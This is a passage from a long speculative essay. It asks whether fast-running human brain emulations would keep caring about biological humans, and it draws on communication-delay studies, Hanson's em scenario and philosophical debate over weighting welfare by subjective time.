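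Supporters of the effect have a reasonable answer. Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, point out that synchrony still improved people's attitudes when experimenters didn't know who was in which group, and that it increased feelings of closeness in a virtual-reality experiment where neither participants nor experimenters knew. They also cite studies of babies, who are unlikely to be guessing what a psychologist wants. Moving in time probably makes people feel somewhat closer, but it is less clear that it makes them help.

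An upload could get whatever benefit there is by slowing down to dance, but the benefit might not last long by human clocks. Cross, Michael and colleagues found in *Still want to help?* that people who had made coordinated movements with a partner were over three times more likely to give that partner their time when asked 24 hours later. For an upload that went back to k = 1,000 after the dance, 24 hours of its own experience would pass in about 86 calendar seconds.

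### Crews that drift from mission control

Experiments on conversation last minutes, while uploads would live with delay all the time. The nearest human parallel is a crew on a simulated space mission. In SIRIUS-19, three women and three men spent 120 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. They could phone mission control without delay during the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes each way.

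Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) found in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* that the crew made 320 phone calls, totalling 11 hours, in the first ten days. When phone calls became possible again for the last ten days, they made only 34, totalling 77 minutes. Their video messages fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week by the end, and they mentioned problems and made requests less often. Contact rose for a while during the simulated Moon landing and then fell again.

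Supolkina and colleagues saw the same drift, which they call "detachment", in the earlier Mars-500 experiment. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* reports that six men spent 520 days in isolation, communicating only by email and video messages, with delays of up to 20 minutes. Crew and mission control grew more and more dissatisfied with each other. Because neither could quickly confirm what the other thought, they began to act on assumptions.

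These crews came from the same world as the people in mission control and expected to return to it within months, yet they still drifted away, so shared origins alone may not be enough to keep groups close. The experiments are weak evidence that delay caused the drift, because each crew had only six people and no similar crew went without the delay for comparison. Supolkina and colleagues note that a crew needs less advice once it has learned the job. That could explain why the crew didn't go back to phoning when the delay ended, although they may also have lost the habit of contact.

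The researchers also left private messages out of their analysis for ethical reasons. They measured how often the crew talked to their supervisors, and people can talk to a supervisor less without caring less about their families. Similarly, an upload that stopped reporting to a human employer might still keep in touch with its family.

The delays people have lived with were short by an upload's standards. The table's last column shows how quickly a human would have to answer for the wait to feel the same to an upload.

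| Situation | Wait as people experienced it | Equivalent wait for a human's answer at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gap in conversation | 0.2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| Longest delay in the telephone experiments | 1.2 seconds | 0.0012 seconds |
| SIRIUS-19, message there and back | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Mars-500, longest delay | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Letter from London to Calcutta by sailing ship | About 5.5 months | About 4 hours |

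If a person paused for two seconds before speaking, an upload would subjectively wait longer than the longest communication delay in Mars-500. If uploads drifted away from biological humans at the same subjective rate as the SIRIUS-19 crew drifted from its outside contacts, the 120-day process would take less than three calendar hours.

The upload might also have an advantage over the crew, because news of humans would stay current for longer in its subjective time. Life moved at the same pace in Moscow and in the capsule, so news went out of date equally fast in both directions. If DigiDave's mother sent him a message about her health, it would probably still be accurate several subjective months later. Her knowledge of him would go out of date within minutes, and advice that took her ten minutes to write would reach him a week after he asked for it. Uploads could therefore easily keep up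 with news of humans, but humans would struggle to tell them anything useful.

### Slowing down, and what it would cost

The crews could not remove the delay, but an upload could, because its speed depends on its hardware. In Overcoming Bias' *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson notes that two ems running at very different speeds could talk naturally if the slower one moved to faster hardware for a while. A biological human can't do that, so the upload would have to slow down, or stay fast and start a slow copy of itself.

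Running the slow copy would be cheap. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out Hanson's reasoning. An upload needs computing power, which rises with its speed, and memory, which stays about the same however fast it runs. If c is the cost of the computing for one upload at human speed and m is the cost of its memory, then:

running cost per calendar hour = c × k + m

While computing makes up most of the cost, halving the speed roughly halves the total. Slowing down keeps saving substantial money until c × k falls to about the size of m. Hanson used hardware prices and estimates of how much computing and memory a brain uses to calculate that this would happen between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

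At human speed, memory would add at most about a millionth to the cost of running an upload, so a copy at k = 1 would cost almost exactly a thousandth as much as an upload at k = 1,000. These figures are rough and depend on how the prices of memory and computing change, but even at the cautious end of the range, memory would have to become about a million times more expensive relative to computing before it mattered much at human speed. Giving each of the world's roughly eight billion people a full-time companion at human speed would take about as much computing as running eight million uploads at k = 1,000.

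An upload could afford a slow copy even on the subsistence wages that Hanson predicts, because the copy would raise the upload's running costs by only 0.1%. Biological humans could also pay for the copies, since they are collectively rich in his scenario.

### Living at two speeds

The greater drawback would be lost time. An upload that slowed down to talk with its mother for an hour would return to colleagues who had lived through six weeks. If it slowed down for a day, it would miss almost three years of their time. A week would mean missing 19 years, and a month 82 years, by which time most of the people it had worked with would have retired.

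The original can avoid this by starting a copy to have the conversation while he keeps working, but then only the copy remembers it. Nobody knows how to merge the memories of two uploads, so DigiDave could learn what his mother said only from a report or a recording, as if he had sent someone else to visit her.

The slow copy could stay slow and become the DigiDave his mother knows. This might be the best arrangement for her, because he would remember every call and age at her pace, but he would soon know little about fast society. The fast DigiDave could instead send a new copy every day. Each copy would arrive knowing the current state of fast society but would not remember the previous day's visit. After a calendar week, the fast DigiDave would have lived nineteen years since sending the first copy.

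A copy could do better by living slowly and making short visits to the fast world. A subjective week at k = 1,000 would take it away from humans for only ten calendar minutes. If it spent 43 minutes of each day at that speed, it would have a subjective month to catch up on the 2.7 years it had missed in the fast world and to argue on behalf of the people it knew. It would cost about 3% as much to run as a full-time fast upload.

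Even this arrangement would wear the copy out in a little over three calendar years, because it would live through about 31 subjective days for every calendar day and Hanson allows a century for a career. It would also spend only about one subjective day in 31 with humans. That is still more time than many people spend with their parents, and much better than contact at high speed, when humans would seem to stand still.

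### Who would choose to be the slow one

An upload considering making a slow copy would have to accept that the copy would remember choosing this and then find itself left behind. Uploads with close family among biological humans might agree willingly, but few humans would have family among the uploads. Other humans would depend on uploads who were curious about them, felt a duty to them or wanted the money.

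Paid contact may produce less affection than friendship. Doctors and carers often become fond of the people they look after, but workers who deal with complaints all day may not. Hanson expects faster speeds to carry higher status, so uploads might also see work at human speed as a dead end. Some would probably take it anyway, just as some people take poorly paid jobs they find worthwhile.

If the uploads who cared most about humans slowed down and never sped up again, the remaining fast uploads would on average care less. Sending a slowed-down copy avoids this, because the sympathetic original stays fast. But an original that sent a copy to look after its mother might feel that it had done its part and think about her less often.

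Humans could also send uploads of themselves to speak for them in the fast world. Each envoy would start with all the interests and loyalties of the person it was copied from. But after a calendar month it would have lived among uploads for 82 years, longer than most people have lived, and that person might no longer recognise its opinions.

### Whether sympathy would reach those who decide

A slow copy's fondness for humans would protect them only if it influenced powerful uploads, who would probably be among the fastest. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that a faster mind can out-think its rivals in a negotiation, so speed is more valuable in more important arguments. He concludes that leaders at higher levels of an organisation would run faster. If he is right, the uploads with the most influence over humans would also find human company hardest.

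A slow copy could not keep up with their debates without speeding up. For each minute it spent talking, uploads at k = 1,000 would have nearly seventeen hours to discuss what it had said, and they might vote before it finished. It would have to send written arguments or make the kind of visits described above.

Liking one human may make an upload think better of other humans. *GrooVR* describes a study in which Hungarians walked in silence for two minutes with a member of the Roma minority. Those who walked in step with their companion became less prejudiced against Roma people in general than those who did not. In that study, sympathy spread within one person's mind, but a slow copy's sympathy would have to spread to other minds that had not shared its experience.

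Something similar happens among humans. People tend to think better of another group when they know that a friend has friends in it, an effect psychologists call "extended contact". The fast original would have unusually good reason to believe its slow copy, since the two would share every memory up to the moment of copying. That trust would probably weaken as they grew apart, with the original changing a thousand times faster than the copy.

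The other fast uploads might also suspect that the slow copy had taken the humans' side. Foreign ministries move diplomats every few years partly because they have the same worry about those who stay too long in one country. A slow copy would have to end its posting after about 26 hours to miss only three years of fast society.

### Retired uploads

Retired uploads might connect the two populations better than envoys would. They would run more slowly than workers, and their numbers would grow quickly because a full career at k = 1,000 lasts only about five calendar weeks. If the number of working ems doubled every month along with the economy, and they all retired after a full career, there would be roughly three retirees for every four workers. But Hanson told MIT IDE that most ems would be short-lived copies that end or retire after only a few hours, so the true proportion could be very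 different.

Retirees who chose to run at human speed would be natural company for biological humans. Without careers, they would have time to talk, and they would remember both a human childhood and a century of fast work. Hanson also expects humans and retirees to share a strong interest in what comes after the em era. Together they would form a much larger group of slow people than humans alone.

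Fast workers would have a selfish reason to listen to slow minds, because they would slow down themselves when they retired. An upload in the middle of its career would be less than three calendar weeks from retirement, and if its society ignored slow minds, it would soon be ignored too. Many young people have a stake in decent pensions for the same reason. But this self-interest would protect biological humans only if the rules covered everyone who lived slowly, and workers could secure their own retirement with a law that applied only to uploads.

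Retirees might also choose to run slower than human speed. Slowing down further would save them money until memory became the main cost, so someone with modest savings might do it to make them last. To a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, an eighty-year human life would seem to last about 29 days.

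## Counting welfare by subjective time

Slow copies and retired uploads might help preserve some goodwill towards biological humans. But even an upload with no bias against slow people could put humans last for land, electricity or appointments if it measured welfare by how much time each mind experiences. By that measure, an upload at k = 1,000 gets a thousand years' worth of welfare out of each calendar year. This gives fast minds a strong claim to quick service, but a much weaker case for taking things away from humans. Philosophers also disagree about whether the felt length of an experience matters at all.

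### The case for subjective time

Subjective-time weighting is the view that an experience counts in proportion to how long it lasts for the one who has it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky formulated the principle that wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They offered the principle without arguing for it, as an example of a question that human ethics has never had to answer because all humans live at about the same speed.

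Subjective time in this sense differs from a person's impression of time. Someone on a stimulant may think an hour has passed after forty minutes, although their brain has been working at roughly its usual rate. A fast upload actually does more thinking in each second.

Most people who accept counting welfare by subjective time do so because of cases like this one. A computer runs a recorded day of someone's life at human speed, then runs it again a thousand times faster. Both runs contain the same toothache and the same relief when it stops, and the person in them could not tell which run she was in. It would be odd if the toothache in the fast run were only a thousandth as bad. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively accepts this reasoning, holding that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience in the same quantity.

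Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, argues that we should judge a pain by how long it feels, just as we judge an electric shock by how much it hurts and not by its voltage. Schukraft was comparing animals, and estimated that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans do. If so, some animals already have faster minds than ours, yet hardly anyone gives a sparrow's pain extra weight for that reason.

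### The biological share of welfare

Suppose that there are B biological humans and U uploads, and that an average subjective hour is equally good for both. The share of each calendar year's welfare that goes to biological humans is then:

biological share = B / (B + kU)

The table gives the result for eight billion humans.

| Number of uploads | k = 1 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
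| 8 million | 99.9% | 50% | 9% |
| 80 million | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| 800 million | 91% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

At k = 1,000, a population of uploads smaller than London's would have as much total welfare as all biological humans. If the computing power running the uploads then doubled every month, as the economy does in Hanson's scenario, the biological share of welfare would fall from half to 0.1% in ten months.

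Upload speed (k) and the number of uploads (U) affect the human share of subjective time only through their product, kU, which is roughly the amount of computing that uploads use. Humans have half of all subjective time whether there are eight million uploads at k = 1,000 or eight billion at human speed. The human share therefore shrinks as uploads use more computing, even if they all run at k = 1.

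Some experts expect growth on this scale from digital minds in general. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting. The median respondent thought it 65% likely that someone would create a computer system with subjective experience by 2100. Many thought that within a decade of the first such system, these systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans.

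Humans could have a small share of the world's welfare and still have a strong claim to help. People in good health probably have most of the world's welfare, but that is no reason to spend the health budget on them. An impartial upload would ask how much good the next pound or hour could do, which the formula doesn't measure. A cataract operation that restores a human's sight for decades is just as good a use of money when humans have 0.1% of the world's welfare as when they have all of it.

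### Equal hours and unequal waits

Subjective-time weighting counts an hour of toothache equally for a human and an upload, even though an upload running at k = 1,000 experiences that hour in 3.6 calendar seconds. An eighty-year human life counts as eighty subjective years, which is close to the century that Hanson allows for an em's career. If a fire threatened a human and an upload who each had forty subjective years left, the principle would favour neither. If the upload could otherwise have run at k = 1,000 for forty calendar years, the principle would favour saving the upload, because it stood to lose 40,000 subjective years.

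A harm that lasts a fixed amount of clock time lasts longer subjectively for a faster mind. A ten-minute wait is ten minutes for a human but almost seven days for an upload at k = 1,000. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether this makes it more urgent to relieve a fast mind's pain than a human's. Suppose that one technician can treat only one patient at a time, and that each patient is in pain until treated. If the human is treated first, the upload's subjective wait is k times the length of the human's treatment. If the upload is treated first, the human waits only as long as the upload's treatment takes. If the human needs ten minutes, the upload should go first unless its own treatment would take more than a week of clock time. By the same reasoning, it should go ahead of a queue of several hundred humans.

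The same tilt affects anything that fast and slow minds share and that runs on calendar time, such as courts, repair crews, delivery vans and lawmaking. If a bad law takes a year to repeal, an upload running a thousand times faster than a human lives under it for a thousand subjective years, so uploads could reasonably ask for more say over how quickly parliaments work.

However, an upload, unlike a human, can often avoid the wait by pausing itself. A paused upload feels no pain or boredom. A ten-minute pause makes it miss a week of its friends' lives, but that is a milder loss than a week of agony. Pausing also means that in some emergencies the human's need is more urgent. In a power cut, an upload whose memory is safe in storage stops and later resumes, while a human on a ventilator dies. An impartial dispatcher with too little electricity for both should usually keep the hospital running.

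Punishment shows how hard it would be to find one measure of time that suits everyone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, four calendar years would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, which is far too harsh. Four subjective years would pass in 35 hours, so an upload that had maimed a biological human would finish its sentence while the victim was still in hospital.

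### Minds that turn resources into welfare cheaply

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so a simple utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could come close to being utility monsters. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

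Shulman and Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which a digital mind could be a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Several need a redesigned mind, such as one that never tires of a pleasure or one whose only wish is for someone to press a certain red button. An ordinary upload would still get bored and want what people want, but it could need little energy and be quick to copy. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

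Speed is also on their list, but it does not make a subjective year cheaper, because running costs rise in proportion. It does increase how much one individual can use. A rich upload could buy itself a thousand subjective years by next December, which no human could do at any price. Human billionaires soon run out of ways to improve their own lives, but fast uploads could always name a worthwhile use for more money.

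Shulman and Bostrom say that if everyone did what a simple utilitarian theory required, humans who were no longer useful would hand over everything and die out. They do not recommend this, but they show that rejecting utilitarianism protects humans less than people might expect, because ordinary principles can also threaten human survival. If every person, digital or biological, received an equal basic income, the payment would fall below what a human body needs to survive as digital minds multiplied. If the state instead spent the money where it did the most good, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. With one vote per mind, copied digital minds would soon control the budget as well.

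### Uploads with ordinary human values

These arguments do not depend on uploads having strange or hostile values. Most people are not strict utilitarians, but they let costs decide when costs are large enough. The body that advises England's health service on new medicines usually turns down those that cost more than a few tens of thousands of pounds for each year of healthy life they add, and few people attribute this to hatred of patients. An upload could likewise conclude that farmland, clean air and hospitals are an extremely expensive way to produce years of good life. It might then regretfully stop paying for them or discourage humans from having children.

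How far human values would lead uploads in this direction depends on how large the cost difference is and how heavily uploads weigh it. The same health body accepts much higher prices for treatments of very rare diseases. Families spend their savings on a dying grandparent without asking how many strangers the money could have saved. Shulman and Bostrom mention other groups that people protect at great expense, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. An upload copied from someone who approves of such spending would probably approve of some spending on biological humans too.

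A fast uploaded mind would also have a reason to distrust its own calculation. Weighting welfare by subjective time implies that fast minds matter enormously, and people are rarely at their most critical of a theory that makes them important. Hanson's ems earn barely enough to live on, so many of them would be short of money when they considered the argument, which could make them more inclined to accept it.

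### The one-in-ten-thousand compromise

Shulman and Bostrom's main proposal is to share resources very unequally. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would find the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as the first, because the economy would be so large that even 0.01% of it would make them rich. Since each side gives up so little, both have reason to agree to the third policy before they know who will be in charge.

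The growth rates in Hanson's scenario make this more plausible than it sounds. An economy that doubled every month would be over 10,000 times its starting size after fourteen months, and 0.01% of it would be larger than the entire original economy.

But land does not double every month. A ten-thousandth of the Earth's land is about 14,900 square kilometres, or less than two square metres for each of eight billion people. The compromise therefore works only if humans get a small share of total wealth but a large share of the things their bodies need. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources lie in outer space, which would help in the long run, but Hanson's era may last only a year or two.

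Bostrom and Shulman also suggest more generous minimums, such as access to at least a fantastically good life for everyone and perhaps about 10% of all accessible resources for today's humanity, although they think the case for the larger share is weaker. To stop copies from swamping elections and welfare payments, they would consider limiting copying or requiring copies to share the original's single vote. They defend such rules by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would almost certainly restrict reproduction.

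Any settlement would also have to last. One that held for two centuries by the uploads' reckoning would protect humans for about ten weeks.

### Whether felt length matters

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the principle behind all these calculations is probably wrong. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023), he accepts that time can feel slow or fast but doubts that the feeling makes a pain any worse. Beliefs about how long a pain lasted don't change how bad it was. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. So if felt duration matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two accounts of what that could be.

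On the first account, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up compared with events around us. This may be what happens in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it actually took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the account plausible but asks why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster.

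The second account goes back to von Baer, who imagined the people who live for 29 days. It holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Cutting the same pain into more frames does not obviously make it worse, unless there are blank gaps between the frames and a faster rate fills them in. Suppose that each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Filling every gap would make the pain worse by a factor of at most:

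1 + y/x

If bursts and gaps were equally long, speed could at most double the badness of a pain, however large k was. Speed could make a pain a thousand times worse only if we were unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, which is the opposite of what the principle claims.

These arguments are strong against giving extra weight to a person whose mind races in a crisis, but they apply less clearly to uploads. In the car, only the student's thoughts sped up, whereas in an upload the pain and whatever notices it speed up too. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen, makes a similar distinction. A person's mind races if only their thoughts speed up, but the world appears to slow down only if the part that perceives speeds up as well.

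Mogensen answers the case of the recorded life by arguing that two experiences can differ in value even when the person having them can't tell them apart. People assume otherwise when they judge the fast and slow runs equally good. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels one constant pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in the other. At no instant could it tell which case it was in, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

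This defeats the usual form of the argument, but a better version survives. One reader of Mogensen's summary of his paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, replied that slowing a processor's clock does not slow the signals inside it. It only lengthens the idle delay between steps, which seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. Two seconds of pain would normally involve more steps than one second, whereas a slow run of a recorded life involves the same steps with longer pauses. This reply looks right for uploads on ordinary digital hardware.

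The thesis tests the principle with a different thought experiment, in which someone lifts a headset off you in an arcade and you remember that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Few people would agree that this life had held only a few minutes' worth of love and grief. According to the thesis, it is hard to explain why, because a player who had only received false memories of a long life would feel exactly the same on waking.

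### What would follow from counting by the calendar

If welfare were counted by calendar time, an hour by the clock would weigh the same for everyone, and the k = 1 column of the table would apply at every speed. Eight million fast uploads would have a thousandth of the world's welfare instead of half. Biological humans might welcome this, but it would also make a subjective hour of torture a thousand times less bad for an upload at k = 1,000 than for a human, which is very hard to accept.

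Counting welfare by calendar time would not reliably protect humans either. By this count, a happy upload would produce the same welfare per hour at any speed, and slow uploads cost far less, so someone who added up welfare impartially would fill warehouses with extremely slow minds. Hanson's middle estimate is that slowing uploads stops saving money at a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, the hardware for two human-speed uploads could hold more minds than there are people on Earth. Each would take 317 years to live through one second of bliss, and would count as much as a human who lived through the whole 317 years.

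Mogensen thinks counting welfare by calendar time is more plausible than it first appears, but he leaves open that neither calendar nor subjective duration matters in itself. An upload that read this debate would probably end up unsure. For animals, Schukraft thought it about 70% likely that morally relevant differences in subjective time exist, while Mogensen suggests 10–30%.

An upload that is unsure whether subjective or calendar time is the right measure cannot get a definite weight by averaging over the two, because the average depends on the unit. Suppose it thinks subjective time is 20% likely to be right and calendar time 80% likely, with k = 1,000. If the unit is a calendar hour of a human's life, a calendar hour of an upload's life has a 20% chance of being worth 1,000 and an 80% chance of being worth 1, which averages about 201. If the unit is instead the upload's hour, the human's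 hour is worth either a thousandth or 1, which averages about 0.8, so the upload counts for only 1.25 times as much as the human. Each group therefore counts for less when its own hour is the unit. There is no agreed way to choose the unit, so an upload could pick whichever answer suited it.

### Objections to adding up

Even if subjective time is the right measure, many philosophers deny that we should simply add up welfare and choose the largest total. Their objections protect humans from only some parts of the calculation.

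According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A human who lives for eighty years is badly off compared with an upload that could live for 80,000, and so should have priority, but is very fortunate compared with one of Hanson's short-lived copies, which may end after a few hours. Shulman and Bostrom think a mind that dies young when it could have lived for a long time may have an especially strong claim to help. Benefits still add up under the priority view, so enough small benefits to uploads could outweigh a large benefit to a human.

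Theories of rights block the worst conclusions more firmly. Under most of them, it would be wrong for uploads to kill humans or seize their property, however much good this would do elsewhere. But these rights protect what humans already have, and do little to settle who should get new land, public money or the technician's next ten minutes.

Other philosophers compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt the match, because no single viewer's complaint is as serious as Jones's, and the number of viewers makes no difference.

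This reasoning would stop trivial benefits to a billion uploads from outweighing the claims of one human. It doesn't limit the claims of a faster upload, because the extra time all falls within one life. If Jones and a fast upload would both be in pain for the same fifteen minutes, the upload would experience more than ten days of it, so its complaint would be stronger than Jones's even in a one-to-one comparison. Shulman and Bostrom make a related point about the view that morality concerns only people who already exist. Someone who holds that view can ignore the welfare of copies not yet made, but not the extra years that an existing upload gains by running faster.

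Other methods give every individual an equal say, however strong their preferences are. These would remove the advantage of speed, since a fast upload would count once, but not the advantage of numbers. Shulman and Bostrom object that they would also give a thermostat as much say as a person if it counted as having preferences at all. Weighting people by their bargaining power would avoid that problem, but it comes close to the principle that might makes right, and fast uploads would probably be more powerful.

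The last defence is partiality, the view that humans may favour their own species as parents favour their own children and states their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify terrible treatment of other groups, and they doubt that it could exclude digital minds that had become part of our communities. Partiality would help biological humans even less in a world run by uploads. An upload that had spent a subjective century working and making friends among other fast minds could say that they were its community and that it was entitled to put them first.

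## Shared origins, gratitude and common institutions

An upload that put its own community first would still have to decide whether biological humans belonged to it. Uploads would have human parents, human languages and a human history, and the first of them would have living relatives. Because of this common origin, some uploads would probably care deeply about some humans. It is less likely to protect humanity as a whole, because family feeling reaches few people, group loyalties shift, and gratitude tends to fade once people no longer need the help. Hanson puts most of his hope in shared laws and property instead. His argument is strong, but laws that protected one human for a lifetime would have to last for tens of thousands of subjective years for the uploads.

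### Ancestry and resemblance

People tend to care more about species more closely related to them. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed each person 22 pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, apes, insects, plants and a fungus. Some people picked the creature in each pair whose feelings they could understand better, and the rest picked the one they would save first if both were in danger of death. The analysis covered 2,347 European adults.

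When people chose which of two species they found easier to understand, they picked the highest-scoring species in 91% of its pairings and the lowest-scoring in 12%. When they chose which one's life to save, the range was 79% to 8%. Both scores fell as the time since a species' ancestors split from ours increased, up to about 600 million years, and stayed flat beyond that.

On this evidence uploads should feel very close to biological humans, since the two would have split only on the day of the scan. But the participants saw only photographs, and Miralles and colleagues think they were responding to visible human features, which our close relatives tend to share. Sea squirts and starfish are more closely related to us than insects are, but they have no obvious head or front end, and people empathised with them about as little as with plants. Shared ancestry seems to increase empathy mainly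 when it is visible, and biological humans would still look human to an upload, however slowly they moved.

The oak and the tick were exceptions to this pattern. People felt more compassion for the oak than its low empathy score predicted, possibly because oaks are large, upright and long-lived. This is more evidence that slowness doesn't rule out concern. People felt far less compassion for the tick than for other distant species, and the researchers suspect they actively disliked it because it is a parasite. That result is worrying for humans who live on investments, because uploads might see them as parasites too. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Hanson's scenario, points out on Econlib that biological humans in it would contribute nothing to the economy while owning most of it. Revolutionaries have often called landlords parasites before taking their land, even though they belonged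 to the same species.

### Family feeling

Family feeling doesn't seem to require DNA, which an upload lacks. In 2007 the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported that people generally did more favours for siblings they had lived with for longer as children. People seem to treat growing up together as a sign of kinship. If DigiDave, Chalmers's upload, had a sister, he would remember growing up with her and should feel about her much as BioDave does. Hanson expects such feelings to survive uploading. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that uploads would inherit mostly the same desires as humans, including those that no longer serve any purpose.

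Speed would help family ties in one respect. Emigrants often have less reason to keep in touch with home after their parents die, but an upload's hundred-year career at k = 1,000 takes about five weeks of calendar time, so most uploads would have living parents for their whole working lives.

Uploads' devotion to their own relatives would extend to few families. If eight million uploads were all copies of a thousand people, DigiDave's mother would have 8,000 uploaded sons and her neighbor would probably have none. The forum post *3. Uploading* describes a hypothetical upload that became a dictator and wanted real palaces for its biological relatives. Its devotion to them would not help the people whose land it took to build the palaces.

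Some uploads might have mixed feelings even about their parents, who may have agreed to have them scanned as children. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that employers would soon prefer uploads of young people, who adapt more easily, and that the first scans would probably destroy the brain. Companies would therefore ask parents of promising children to consent to such a scan, in return for the child's chance to succeed as an upload.

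### One group or two

Love for a few relatives could matter more if uploads thought of all humans as their own people. Whether they would depends partly on how they defined that group. Hanson and Caplan know the same facts about where ems come from but classify them differently. Hanson calls ems our descendants, while Caplan replied on Econlib that almost everyone else would use that word for future biological humans.

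The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio have spent decades studying what happens when people change whom they count as part of their group. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 1989, two groups of three students met and then worked together. Some sat in alternating seats and took a single name for all six, while others kept their separate seats and names. Students who came to see themselves as one group showed less bias, mainly because they liked the former outsiders more.

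A shared identity can also lead people to help. The psychologist Mark Levine and colleagues (2005) had Manchester United supporters answer questions about their team and then walk to another building. On the way, a runner fell and clutched his ankle. Twelve of 13 supporters helped when he wore a United shirt, compared with three of 10 when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, their rivals, and four of 12 when his shirt was plain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about being a football fan in general. This time eight of 10 helped the United fan and seven of 10 helped the Liverpool fan, but only two of nine helped the man in the plain shirt.

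The samples are small, but the differences are large, and a few minutes of paperwork produced them. An upload that thought of itself as a person with a human past might help a biological human as readily as those supporters helped a Liverpool fan, but it might not after a meeting about the interests of fast workers. Daily life among other uploads would remind it that it was a fast worker far more often than that it had a human past.

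Feeling like one group doesn't guarantee fair treatment, either. In 2009 Tamar Saguy, Dovidio and two other psychologists divided students into two groups and let one of them distribute course credits. The groups first talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Talking about what they had in common led the weaker group to expect a fairer share, but it didn't make the stronger group more generous. Humans who had friendly conversations with uploads might likewise trust them too soon.

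Caplan doubts that the friendliness would last. He predicts on Econlib that within a few of their own generations uploads would have "a radically separate identity and social network", which could lead to violence or even genocide. He thinks this would happen only if uploads had ordinary human psychology, the same resemblance that makes other people hope for sympathy. He expects employers to copy mostly docile, robot-like workers instead, in which case humans would be safe.

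### Gratitude to the people who came before

In a 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said that ems would perhaps regard humans with "nostalgia and gratitude, but not so much respect", much as we regard our ancestors.

Gratitude can make people more helpful. The psychologists Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno (2006) arranged for volunteers' computers to fail and for a stranger, who was working with the researchers, to fix them. When she later asked for help with a long and boring questionnaire, the volunteers she had helped spent more time on it than others did. But she was in the room and had just saved each of them some trouble. Uploads' gratitude to the whole species that invented uploading would be more like Londoners' gratitude to the engineers who built their sewers. Most Londoners would agree that they owe those engineers a lot, but they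 have never had to give anything up in return.

Gratitude also seems to depend on whether the helper is still useful. Benjamin Converse and Ayelet Fishbach reported in 2012 that people appreciated a helper more while working on a task than after finishing it. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans stop being useful almost immediately.

Economic competition might weaken gratitude further. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that uploads whose values led them to earn and reinvest the most would make the most copies of themselves. Over many rounds of copying, the population would stop spending on "frills" that didn't pay for themselves. Supporting an unproductive human out of gratitude seems like such a frill. Selection would be weak against support that took few resources, such as an occasional message from a slow copy, but large sacrifices would be more likely to disappear.

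Humans with money could try to pay uploads to stay loyal. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could sign contracts that pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties. Uploads might then keep acting loyally even after they stopped feeling loyal, provided that they went on enforcing the contracts.

Uploads might also feel they had little to be grateful for. If humans had treated the first uploads as property, or had copied them by the million to work for bare subsistence, the nearest comparison would be the descendants of slaves, who don't usually feel grateful to the slaveholders even if they live in a richer country because their ancestors were taken there.

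### Emigrants and colonists

Emigrants are probably the best human example of people who share ancestors, but no longer a way of life, with those at home. In 2006 the Pew Hispanic Center asked Latino immigrants in the United States whether they sent money home, phoned weekly or had travelled back. About 9% did all three, 63% did one or two, and 28% did none. Those who had arrived recently, or as adults, had stronger ties than those who had come decades earlier or as children.

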